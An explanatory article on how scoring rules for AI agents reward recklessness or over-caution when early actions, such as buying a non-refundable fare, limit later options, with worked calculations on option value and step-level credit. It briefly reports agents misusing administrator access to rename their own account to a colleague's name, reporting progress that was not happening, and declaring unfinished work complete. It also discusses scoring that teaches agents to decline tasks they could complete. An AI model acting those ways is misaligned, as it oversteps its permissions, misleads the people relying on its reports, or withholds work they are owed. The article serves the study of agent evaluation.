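# Scoring AI agents on tasks where early decisions limit later options

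## The problem and a worked example

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a booking system or a command line. It works on a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. Agents now book travel, repair software and handle customer accounts, and a single task may take dozens or hundreds of actions. Developers and researchers measure how well an agent does such work by scoring its attempts at test tasks. They also train agents on these kinds of scores, so an agent can learn bad habits from flawed scoring.

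Scoring gets difficult when an early action limits what the agent can do later. An agent that buys the wrong non-refundable ticket in its second action may do everything after that correctly and still fail. An evaluator could score only the final result, give credit for milestones, or judge each action separately, and these methods can lead to different conclusions about whether buying the ticket was reasonable.

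### Agents, steps, runs and graders

Researchers divide an agent's work into steps. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) study an agent that answers questions by searching documents. Each of its steps consists of a thought, an action and the observation that the action returns. *AgentAtlas* (2026), a study of how to diagnose agents' failures, uses a similar unit, an action plus the resulting observation. Here, a step means the agent's reasoning, its action, and what the environment (the website, database or file system) returns. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full record of one attempt at a task.

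Mehta and Datta's runs end when the agent declares itself finished or reaches the step budget, a cap of 25 steps. Other evaluators cap clock time or the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. The grader can be code, another language model or a person. The guide also separates what an agent reports from what it achieved. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. An outcome score is based only on that final state and is usually pass or fail.

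A run can be scored on more than its outcome. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a task in which an agent arranges a rail trip to a conference, and they check each run in three ways. The first checks that the final state has one valid ticket each way, one suitable hotel and spending within the limit. The second searches the log for broken rules, such as buying a first-class ticket at any point. The third compares the itinerary the agent sent with the actual bookings. To test their graders, they scripted some wrong solutions. One buys a cheap first-class fare that meets the time and budget limits, so it passes the final-state check but fails the rules check.

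Step scoring gives each step of a run its own mark. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs, giving +1 to a step that clearly advances the task, 0 to a reasonable step that achieves little, and −1 to a wrong or harmful one. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Agents can rank differently on step marks than on run marks. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the collection, had the lowest rate of successful runs but a fairly high share of correct steps, because on hard tasks it tended to stop before making many errors.

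Anthropic advises evaluators, in most cases, to grade what an agent produced rather than how it got there, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers didn't foresee. This is sensible when the agent can undo its actions, but when it can't, an agent may reach the same end state in two runs after taking very different risks. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives an example from AgentBench, a set of tests that includes database tasks. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that looked it up.

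### Three ways an early step limits later ones

An early commitment is an early step that removes or worsens later ways to succeed. It can do this by changing the world, using up the budget, or fixing the agent on a wrong belief. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run in which all three happened.

The agent worked in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Its chat login had administrator rights. The agent opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, in a message addressed to Alex. That colleague had no reason to reply, but the agent spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The run ended with nothing copied and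 the account still under its new name. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent itself.

**Changing the world.** Mutating actions, such as purchases and deletions, change the environment, and they differ in how fully an agent can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that receive new requirements while they work, sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can remedy at some loss, and those it cannot remedy at all. Zhu and colleagues' rail trip includes most of these. Searching for trains changes nothing. A Flex fare is fully refundable. A Saver fare is not, and if the agent cancels one, the lost fare still counts against the traveller's limit of 290, leaving less money for the right ticket. An email to the wrong person would belong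 in the last class.

*Revisable by Design* argues that once a requirement has changed, cancellation functions or a workflow that puts irreversible steps last can lower these costs, but a better model or prompt cannot. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that the damage from an early irreversible mistake includes everything that follows from it, because the mistake determines which corrections remain available. Some test designers already require safeguards before such steps. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, the airline agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer before it changes anything in the booking database.

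Looking something up can limit an agent's later options, although it is usually safer than acting. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built 60 small story worlds in which an agent may read some records and then travel back in time to change the past, but whatever it has read stays true. In one world, a dance goes ahead only if a dragon's head left the hall on a van and the dancers go to the right gate. The agent can go back and load the head onto the van. But if it first looks at a photo of the hall, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head still on its stand, in which case the agent can no longer load it. Looking at the photo therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%. In worlds of this type, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the trap record, such as the photo, in 56% of its attempts and succeeded in 67%, against 91% for the best possible policy. Zhang's everyday counterparts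 are a read receipt, which tells the sender that someone has seen the message, and a laboratory test that uses up its only sample.

**Using up the budget.** A harmless step can still make an agent fail a task, because it uses up a turn. *Aegis* (2025) reports tests on tasks confirmed to be solvable within the limits of 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task. Running out of turns or tokens accounted for 45% of failures on retail tasks and 83% on tasks in customer-management software. On the retail tasks, the agent, which used the now old model GPT-4.1, consistently took 4 to 7 turns to fetch the customer's profile and orders. Careful agents are most at risk. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that in WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, an agent that uses extra turns for verification risks hitting the step limit and getting no credit, even if the caution was justified.

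However, the budget accounts for only a minority of unfinished work. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 1,053 runs ended incomplete. Only 219 of them reached the action limit, while in 744 the agent called the work finished with required parts still open. Similarly, in *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents with a 50-step limit, GPT-5.4 correctly reported a ride's fare and arrival time but stopped after 8 steps without pressing the final "Request" button, so no ride was ordered.

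Evaluators also choose the budget, which affects which tasks an agent can complete. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in one cybersecurity suite only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a longer exercise, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. So an agent that starts carefully and runs out of steps may have failed partly because the cap was too low for careful work.

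**Fixing on a wrong belief.** An agent may fail to take better options that are still open. Mehta and Datta call it premature commitment when an agent settles early in a way that rules out a useful revision. Settling early can also be harmless, and the two cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions ten times each and compared its internal activations at the fourth step across the repeats. When the activations were more alike, the lengths of the runs tended to vary less. But the activations were about as similar on questions the model nearly always got right as on those where it mostly kept to the same wrong answer. *DeepRewind* (2026), a paper on research agents, says the harm accumulates as a commitment narrows the hypotheses, suppresses conflicting information and makes recovery harder.

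Zhu and colleagues set up a situation where a belief of this kind decides the result. In one version of their rail task, the first booking returns only the word "submitted", with a note that the result is not yet confirmed. Buying again leaves the traveller with two tickets if the booking went through, and carrying on leaves the traveller with none if it did not. The agent can find out which is true by checking the list of bookings. The researchers tested fifteen openly downloadable models on twelve tasks with an ambiguous reply like this. The agents completed 67 of 180 runs when the operation had taken effect and 14 of 180 when it had not. In 235 of the 310 runs that reached such a reply, the agent neither completed a relevant check nor successfully retried the operation.

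Failure to revise seems to be common elsewhere too. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed agents working on scientific tasks with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, none of them a current model. In 68% of the records, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and in 71% they never updated a belief. The second figure may include agents that were right from the start and had nothing to update. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at failed runs. They had a language model annotate 95 of them, and in 72% it found that evidence against the error had appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on the evidence. Some agents noticed that they were in a loop and made a new plan, but the new plan typically changed the next action and kept the belief that had caused the loop.

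### The booking example

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday errands from Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, includes a 20-day family trip to Japan for which the mother's passport has too little validity left. Nobody tells the agent this. If it buys the flights before checking the passport, the mother may not be able to use her ticket.

A simpler trip, with invented numbers, makes it possible to compare scoring rules exactly. An agent must arrange a journey, and a grader looks at four checkpoints, meaning requirements that it can mark as met or not met:

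- The traveller has a flight booking.
- The traveller has a hotel booking.
- The agent has sent a confirmation.
- The dates are valid for the traveller's visa.

At the start, the agent finds a non-refundable fare. It can buy the fare at once, assuming the dates are fine. It can check the visa rules first, which uses up steps. Or it can decline the task.

| Choice | Meets all four checkpoints | Meets three, with the wrong dates | Meets none |
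|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the non-refundable fare at once | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Check the visa rules first | 70% | 10% | 20% (runs out of steps with nothing booked) |
| Decline the task | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These percentages are hypothetical. The 10% in the middle row represents runs in which the agent checks the rules but still buys the wrong fare.

A run that passes three of the four checkpoints leaves the traveller with a flight and a hotel for dates on which the visa is not valid, and the airline will not refund the fare. A run that ends with nothing booked loses the traveller some time, but someone can try again. Its final state is the same as that of a run in which the agent declined, even though one agent was partway through a sensible plan and the other never began. Real graders give the same score to runs that differ even more. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an observation by Kapoor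 and colleagues that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that leaks the user's credit card and to one that abstains.

Checking first produces a usable trip more often than buying at once, and a useless ticket much less often. But one run in five with checking ends with no ticket, which never happens when the agent buys at once. Declining wastes no money but never gets the traveller to their destination. A scoring rule that ranks buying at once above checking rewards recklessness on this task. Ranking declining above checking rewards excess caution, unless a wasted fare would hurt this traveller far more than a successful trip would help. The ranking of the three choices changes with the scoring rule. Another problem is deciding how much of the blame for a ruined trip belongs to the moment of purchase.

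## What each way of scoring a whole run rewards

A score becomes an incentive when developers use it to choose between agents or to train one. An evaluator can find out which behaviour a scoring rule favours by comparing the average scores of the choices open to the agent. In the booking example, the agent can buy the non-refundable fare at once, check the visa rules first, or decline.

### Pass or fail, and credit for checkpoints

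A pass-or-fail rule gives a run 1 point for meeting all four checkpoints and 0 otherwise. Buying at once averages 0.40, checking first 0.70 and declining 0, so the rule rewards checking. That result is sensible, but it depends on these success rates. The rule gives 0 both to a run that wastes the fare and to a run that ends with nothing booked. If checking took more steps, and so succeeded in only 35% of runs and left nothing booked in the rest, buying at once would score higher even though it would still waste the traveller's money in 60% of runs.

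Declining is never the best choice under this rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved the equivalent for question answering in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Under pass-or-fail grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because some guess always has a chance of being right. By the same reasoning, an agent with a 1% chance of booking the right trip and a 99% chance of wasting the fare should buy under this rule.

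Another common rule scores a run by the share of checkpoints it meets. A run with the wrong dates meets three of four, so it scores 0.75. Buying at once now averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85, while checking first averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.775, so the reckless choice scores higher. Over 100 runs, an agent that switches from buying to checking gains 30 complete trips and avoids 50 useless tickets, but ends with nothing booked 20 times. It gains 30 points from the complete trips but loses 37.5 for avoiding the useless tickets, even though avoiding them is good for the travellers.

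Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit makes sense there because the unfinished work does no damage and a colleague can take over. In the booking example, though, the flight and the hotel are useful only if the dates are valid.

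An evaluator can mix the two rules, putting weight w on full completion and the rest on checkpoints:

- Buy at once: 0.85 − 0.45w
- Check first: 0.775 − 0.075w

Checking scores higher than buying at once when w exceeds 0.2. At w = 0.5, checking scores 0.7375 and buying scores 0.625. Buying at once scores higher whenever a run with the wrong dates gets more than 0.6 credit. A weight tuned on one task may also reward recklessness on another. If checking succeeded in 60% of runs instead of 70%, and ran out of steps in 30% instead of 20%, w would have to exceed 0.47 for checking to score higher.

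### Penalties for a wrong purchase

None of these rules charges the agent for the wasted fare. An evaluator can do this by starting from the pass-or-fail score and subtracting a penalty L whenever the agent buys a ticket for the wrong dates. With L = 1, one wasted ticket cancels out one successful trip. The averages become:

- Buy at once: 0.4 − 0.6L
- Check first: 0.7 − 0.1L
- Decline: 0

Checking scores higher than buying at every penalty L. Buying scores lower than declining once L exceeds two thirds, and checking scores lower than declining once L exceeds 7. Above 7, an agent that declines every trip gets the best score, which is too cautious unless a wasted ticket really is more than seven times as bad as a successful trip is good.

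| Scoring rule | Buy at once | Check first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0.40 | **0.70** | 0 |
| Share of checkpoints met | **0.85** | 0.775 | 0 |
| Half completion, half checkpoints | 0.625 | **0.7375** | 0 |
| Pass or fail, with L = 1 | −0.20 | **0.60** | 0 |
| Pass or fail, with L = 8 | −4.40 | −0.10 | **0** |

The result also depends on which failures the evaluator penalises. If every failed attempt costs L, including those that run out of steps with nothing booked, checking scores 0.7 − 0.3L on average, so declining scores higher once L exceeds about 2.3. A grader that penalises unfinished work as heavily as damaging work can therefore teach agents to decline tasks they would usually complete.

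For a single decision there is a general rule. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p if it acts, scores 1 for success and −L for failure, and scores 0 if it does nothing. Acting averages p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when

p > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 1, the agent should act if it is more than 50% likely to succeed. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold, though the models tested seldom followed it.

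Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold instead. They choose a confidence level t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is the same formula turned round. They also propose putting the rule into the question: answer only if you are more than t confident, since a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" costs nothing. (Their paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

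In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the correct figure and add an equivalent version without penalties, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. If t is 0.75, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They want evaluators to state the rule because no single penalty suits every use. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

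Large penalties for wrong answers can put a useless system at the top of a ranking. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models averaged below zero, even though they were told with each question how wrong answers would count. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. If mistakes are that harmful, the program should rank first. Otherwise, the ranking is a poor guide to which model would be more useful.

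### The value of waiting

The threshold L/(1 + L) applies when the agent must either act now or do nothing. In a longer task the agent can often find out more first, and following the threshold can then make it act too soon or give up too soon. Buying at once has a 40% chance of success. With a penalty of 0.5 the threshold is one third, so the agent buys and averages 0.10, when checking first would have averaged 0.65. With a penalty of 1 the threshold rises to 50%, so the agent declines and scores 0, when checking first would have averaged 0.60.

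The mistake is to compare buying with zero. The agent should compare it with the value of waiting, meaning the best average score it can get if it does not commit yet. If W stands for that value, the agent should buy at once only when

p > (L + W)/(1 + L).

Buying at once would need a success chance above 77% with a penalty of 0.5 and above 80% with a penalty of 1.

Economists worked on this problem in the 1970s, asking when a society should develop land that it could never restore. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the main idea, and Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model in its simplest form. A planner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. The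 planner doesn't know at first how much either choice will be worth later, but finds out before the second period begins.

Fisher compares two ways of valuing the decision to wait. A planner who expects to learn can choose the better option in each possible future, and so expects the average of the best outcomes. A planner who ignores this picks the option with the better average now and sticks to it. Writing B(0) and B(1) for the uncertain later benefits of preserving and developing, and E for an average over possible futures, the difference between the two valuations is

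E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)]).

Choosing after new information arrives is at least as good as choosing before it, so the difference in value between the two is never negative. This difference is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so a planner who cares only about average returns has the same reason to wait.

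Acting now can be best even when the quasi-option value is positive. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that a planner should act now only if the net present value of acting, compared with never acting, exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and what Traeger calls the simple option value. The simple option value is what it is worth to be able to act later even if no news arrives.

With one more assumption, we can work out these quantities for the booking example under pass-or-fail scoring. Buying now is worth 0.40 more than never buying. Suppose the agent used up the steps needed for a check but learned nothing from it. It would still run out of steps in 20% of runs and would buy a suitable fare in 40% of the rest, so it would succeed in 32% of runs, and the simple option value is 0.32. The information from the check raises the success rate to 70%, so the quasi-option value is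 the difference, 0.38. The two values add up to 0.70, which is more than the 0.40 from buying now, so the agent should wait. The one-shot threshold leaves out both values because it only compares acting now with never acting.

*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) makes a similar comparison for problems in which information improves while opportunities expire. It distinguishes acting now, choosing now but acting later, and choosing after the information arrives. Waiting is better when the gain from the information exceeds the loss from the delay. In the booking example, the delay subtracts 0.08 and the information adds 0.38. But if the only suitable fare sold out during half of the otherwise successful checks, checking would succeed 35% of the time, and under pass-or-fail scoring the agent should buy at once.

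The land model also assumes that the planner learns by letting time pass. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning, because the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. An AI agent usually has to look for information, which uses up steps, and in Zhang's story worlds looking could rule out success. Sometimes an agent can learn only by acting, as when it runs a program to see whether a change works. The value of information can then favour acting early, preferably on a disposable copy.

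An agent may also need to investigate before it has a good reason to decline. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when agents should refuse to act, sorts such reasons by the information needed to notice them. Some are visible in the request and others in the list of available tools, but some appear only in what the tools return. A visa problem that the agent can find only by checking belongs to the last group. An agent that declines this trip on its first move may be right, but it could not have known about the problem when it declined.

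*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a rule for abstaining partway through. At each step, the model stops if the expected value of continuing is below the reward for abstaining. The paper proves that a model using this rule does at least as well, on average, as it would by never stopping early or by abstaining at once.

The booking agent that checks first still buys the wrong fare in 10% of runs. If it declined in those runs instead, its average score would be 0.70 at any penalty, and declining at the start would never be the best choice. So a high penalty need not make an agent too cautious if it can recognise a bad purchase before making it.

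### Charging for steps

Extra steps use computing time and keep the user waiting, so an evaluator may subtract points for each one. Let K be the total subtracted for the steps that the visa check adds. Under pass-or-fail scoring, checking first averages 0.70 − K, and buying at once scores higher on average when K is above 0.30. At 0.05 points per step, this happens when the check adds seven or more steps.

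If a wrong purchase also loses 1 point, buying averages −0.20, so it is no longer attractive. Checking stays best until K passes 0.60, after which the agent should decline. The same kind of deduction can therefore make an agent reckless or too cautious, depending on what else the score includes.

The step limit already penalizes checking, since it causes one run in five to end with nothing booked. An additional penalty per step is reasonable if those steps have a downside for the user besides the risk of an unfinished task. If the evaluator adds the penalty only to encourage finishing on time, the score counts the same problem twice.

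Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out a complete version of this trade-off. A small model is working on an answer and can hand over to a stronger model at any step. Each further step by the small model costs κ, handing over costs γ, and a wrong final answer costs L. If b is the chance that the small model will get the answer right, q the stronger model's chance and n the number of steps left, the two costs are:

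- Hand over now: γ + (1 − q)L
- Finish alone: nκ + (1 − b)L

The small model should hand over when b < q − γ/L + nκ/L. With invented values of q = 0.9, γ = 2, L = 10 and κ = 0.1, it should hand over ten steps from the end if its chance of success is below 80%, and at the last step if that chance is below 70%.

Shaikh calls this rule myopic because it leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding. The full solution works backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, it compares the cost of handing over with κ plus the average cost of the best decision after one more step. Continuing leaves the model other options besides finishing alone, so the full solution may continue where the myopic rule would hand over, but never the reverse.

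This helps because the next step may bring good or bad news, and the model can respond differently to each. That is true even though its estimate after the next step will, on average, equal its estimate now. The land planner benefits from waiting for the same reason. The full solution also requires an accurate estimate of b, and Shaikh's main result is that the extra loss from poor decisions depends on how well calibrated that estimate is. Shaikh's test with real models used a constant threshold, so it did not test the full solution.

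An average loss can also hide a small chance of a very bad result. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an agent that relies on stored information that may be out of date. The agent can proceed, abstain, or use part of a limited budget on another check. It can proceed only if the expected loss and the probability of a serious loss are each within a set limit. The paper uses the exact solution to this problem as a reference for evaluating agents, while the deployed agent follows a simpler method. On small tasks, evaluators could likewise compare an agent's choices with the best possible policy, as Zhang did in the story worlds.

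### Several attempts at the same task

An agent's results vary between attempts, so evaluators often run each task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, although for coding it often cares most about the first attempt. It recommends pass^k for agents that customers rely on every time.

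The two measures favour different strategies. Suppose one strategy always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt.

| | Always solves the same 60% | Solves any task 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The steady strategy does better on a single attempt, but under pass@k the variable strategy overtakes it at k = 2, scoring 0.64 against 0.60. Reporting pass@5 therefore rewards agents for trying something different each time, even if most attempts fail.

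Making several attempts is fine when failures cost nothing, but a failed attempt at the booking task can waste a fare, and pass@5 ignores that loss. If attempts are independent, pass@5 is 0.92 for the agent that buys at once and 0.998 for the agent that checks first, so the gap of 30 percentage points between their single-attempt success rates shrinks to less than 8. Over the five attempts, the agent that buys at once would waste an average of three fares, and the agent that checks first would waste half a fare. Anthropic advises evaluators to start every test attempt from a clean environment, which makes the attempts comparable, but a real traveller would not get the wasted fares back.

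Pass^k can also reward recklessness. Suppose buying at once has a 40% success rate because the first fare has valid dates on 40% of trips, and buying works every time on those trips. Suppose also that checking first has an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt at every trip. Over five attempts, buying at once scores 0.40 on pass^5, while checking first scores 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The reckless agent scores higher because it succeeds on the same trips every time. It already leads at three attempts, by 0.40 to 0.34.

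Neither measure gives credit for declining, since both count it as a failed attempt. Pass^k rewards consistency, and an agent can be consistent without being careful. An evaluator who cares about wasted tickets has to count them separately or include a penalty for them in each attempt's score.

### Agents that do not know the score

These calculations show what an agent should do if it wants a high score. A natural objection is that an agent cannot aim for a score it hasn't been told about or trained on, so it will buy or check as it would have anyway, and the scoring rule will only describe the result.

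This is true of a single run, but developers compare agents, prompts and tools, and keep the ones that score well. Kalai and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that this selection happens throughout the development of language models, including in the choice of training data and algorithms. Companies that use the models also choose among them, and benchmark scores increasingly inform decisions about which models to deploy, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*.

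The 2026 experiment shows that changing only the scoring can change whether a developer would adopt a method. The researchers tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges its answers inconsistent. In the comparison described here, the questions did not mention any scoring rule. With GPT-5, the method lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer looking at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the method raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28, so a developer using that score would adopt it. The other three models showed the same reversal.

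That experiment used single questions, with no early commitments, but a developer could choose between booking agents in the same way. One prompt might tell the agent to book promptly, and another might tell it to check entry rules first. If they produce the percentages in the example, and the developer scores 50 runs of each by the share of checkpoints met, the reckless first prompt will score higher about nine times in ten, even if the agent doesn't know it is being scored.

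The choice of test tasks also affects what a score rewards. Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization." If evaluators test only whether an agent searches the web when it should, they may end up with one that searches for almost everything. When Anthropic built web search for Claude, its team also tested questions that the model should answer from memory, and finding a balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and tests. A booking test in which every fare had valid dates would have a similar problem. An agent that bought at once would always succeed, while one that checked first would sometimes run out of steps, so developers would learn to remove the check.

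Developers can also select only from the agents and prompts they try, and small score differences may have nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. Anthropic found that changing the computing resources available in the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 moved scores by 6 percentage points. The reckless booking prompt leads by only 7.5 points under checkpoint scoring, so a difference in test conditions could hide much of that lead or exaggerate it.

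## How much a single step costs: the theory of step-level credit

A score for the whole run can rank buying at once against checking first, but it can't show how much the purchase contributed to a ruined trip. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing credit or blame for a final result among the steps that led to it. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The basic idea is to measure a step by how much it changes the agent's prospects.

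### The value of a partly finished run

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the prefix value as the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from a given point in a run with its remaining budget. Let h_t stand for everything that has happened up to step t, B for the step budget, and Y for the final result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The prefix value is then

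V(h_t) = Pr(Y = 1 | h_t, this agent, B − t steps left).

Before the first step, the value V is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and after the last step it is 1 or 0. The value drop at step t is V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t). A negative drop means the agent's chances improved.

If we add up the drops along a run of T steps, every value except the first and the last cancels out:

(V(h_0) − V(h_1)) + (V(h_1) − V(h_2)) + … + (V(h_{T−1}) − V(h_T)) = V(h_0) − Y.

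The drops form a telescoping sum, so on a failed run, where Y is 0, they add up to the agent's starting chance of success. Shen and colleagues divide each step's drop by that starting chance to get its share of the blame. The shares add up to 100%, and a step that raises the chance of success gets a negative share.

An agent that starts with a 5% chance of success loses only 5 percentage points by failing, so its failure is weak evidence that any particular step was a mistake. Shen and colleagues treat a task as doomed from the start if the agent succeeds at it no more than one time in eight.

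The prefix value depends on the number of steps left, so even a harmless lookup can lower it. This hardly matters with 50 steps left, but it may determine whether the run succeeds when only two remain.

### Separating the decision from luck

Suppose an agent buys the non-refundable fare at once in half of its runs and checks the visa rules first in the other half. Its chance of success is 0.40 if it buys at once and 0.70 if it checks first, so under pass-or-fail scoring it starts with a prefix value of 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.55. If it buys at once, its chance of success falls from 0.55 to 0.40. If the dates then turn out to be invalid, it falls from 0.40 to 0. The choice to buy accounts for 0.15 of the total drop (27%), and the invalid dates account for 0.40 (73%).

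In another run, the agent makes the same choice and the dates are valid. The choice still lowers the expected score by 0.15, and the valid dates then raise it by 0.60. An outcome score gives the first purchase 0 and the second 1, even though the agent had the same information and made the same choice both times.

The advantage of an action measures the part that belongs to the choice. Let Q(s, a) be the average result if the agent takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual, and let V(s) be the average result before it has chosen. The advantage is

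A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

For this agent, buying has an advantage of 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15, and checking has an advantage of +0.15.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, extend this to chance events. They treat the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature, and give each of its moves an advantage too: the value of the situation that follows, minus the average value of the situations that could have followed. Without discounting (the practice of counting later rewards for less), they show that for any run

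final result = starting value + advantages of the agent's actions + advantages of nature's moves.

Their example is a lottery in which two people pick numbers and one wins. Both picks were equally good, so the whole difference in outcome is due to nature. The booking agent's runs break down as follows.

| Run | Starting value | First choice | Everything after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at once, dates wrong | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.40 | 0 |
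| Buys at once, dates valid | 0.55 | −0.15 | +0.60 | 1 |
| Checks first, succeeds | 0.55 | +0.15 | +0.30 | 1 |
| Checks first, fails | 0.55 | +0.15 | −0.70 | 0 |

The agent in the last row gets credit for checking even though its run failed. In the two runs where the agent checked, the fourth column combines the effects of luck and the agent's later actions, such as buying the wrong fare after reading the rules. A finer breakdown would separate the two.

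A value drop measured only between whole steps can mix the effect of the agent's choice with luck. A step includes the environment's reply, so if the airline's confirmation reveals the bad dates, the evaluator sees a single drop of 0.55. To separate the two, the evaluator also needs the value after the agent acts but before the reply arrives. If nothing in the environment is random, the drop comes entirely from the choice and equals the advantage with its sign reversed.

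The split also depends on what the evaluator treats as chance. Visa rules don't change between attempts, so on any one trip the first fare either has valid dates or doesn't. The figures above average over many trips that look alike to the agent. In the earlier case, buying always works on the 40% of trips with valid dates, and checking works 70% of the time on every trip. If an evaluator restarts the agent many times on one trip with bad dates, the agent starts with a 35% chance of success, and buying reduces that to zero. The evaluator then attributes the whole 0.35 loss to the purchase and none of it to luck. On a trip with valid dates, buying raises the chance from 85% to 100%, so the same purchase gets a credit of 0.15.

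Averaged over all trips, the loss from the purchase is still 0.6 × 0.35 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.15. But an evaluator who replays single trips will praise or blame the same decision according to a fact the agent didn't know. To judge the decision, the evaluator has to average over trips that the agent couldn't tell apart. The single-trip figure is more useful for repairing a run, because it shows where the agent lost that trip.

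### The agent's own habits or the best policy

An agent that always checks starts with a value of 0.70. If it buys immediately this once, the purchase lowers its value by 0.30, twice the drop for an agent that buys half the time. For an agent that always buys, the purchase doesn't change the value, because it was going to buy anyway.

| Agent | Starting value | Cost of buying, against its own habits | Cost of buying, against the best policy |
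|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys at once | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Buys at once half the time | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Always checks first | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Grading an agent against its own habits therefore fails to penalize a reckless habit. The grades are also useless for comparing agents, because an agent's advantages always average zero over its own runs. For example, the half-and-half agent scores −0.15 when it buys and +0.15 when it checks.

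The last column measures each choice against the best available policy, so every agent now loses 0.30 each time it buys at once. The average loss per run is 0.30 for the agent that always buys, 0.15 for the half-and-half agent and zero for the one that always checks. Subtracting these losses from 0.70 gives the agents' success rates, so these step grades rank the agents in the same order as their outcomes would, but with less noise. An evaluator needs about 20 runs of each agent before the gap between success rates of 40% and 70% is twice its standard error. With an exact value for each choice, the evaluator can see the loss the first time an agent buys.

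*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who built the story worlds), a survey of credit assignment, defines credit as the difference between the result of the action taken and the result of a stated reference action, given a stated way of continuing afterwards. Buying has a credit of −0.15 if the reference is the half-and-half agent's usual behaviour, −0.30 if it is checking, and +0.40 if it is declining, since declining never succeeds. A reported credit of −0.15 therefore means little unless the evaluator states the reference.

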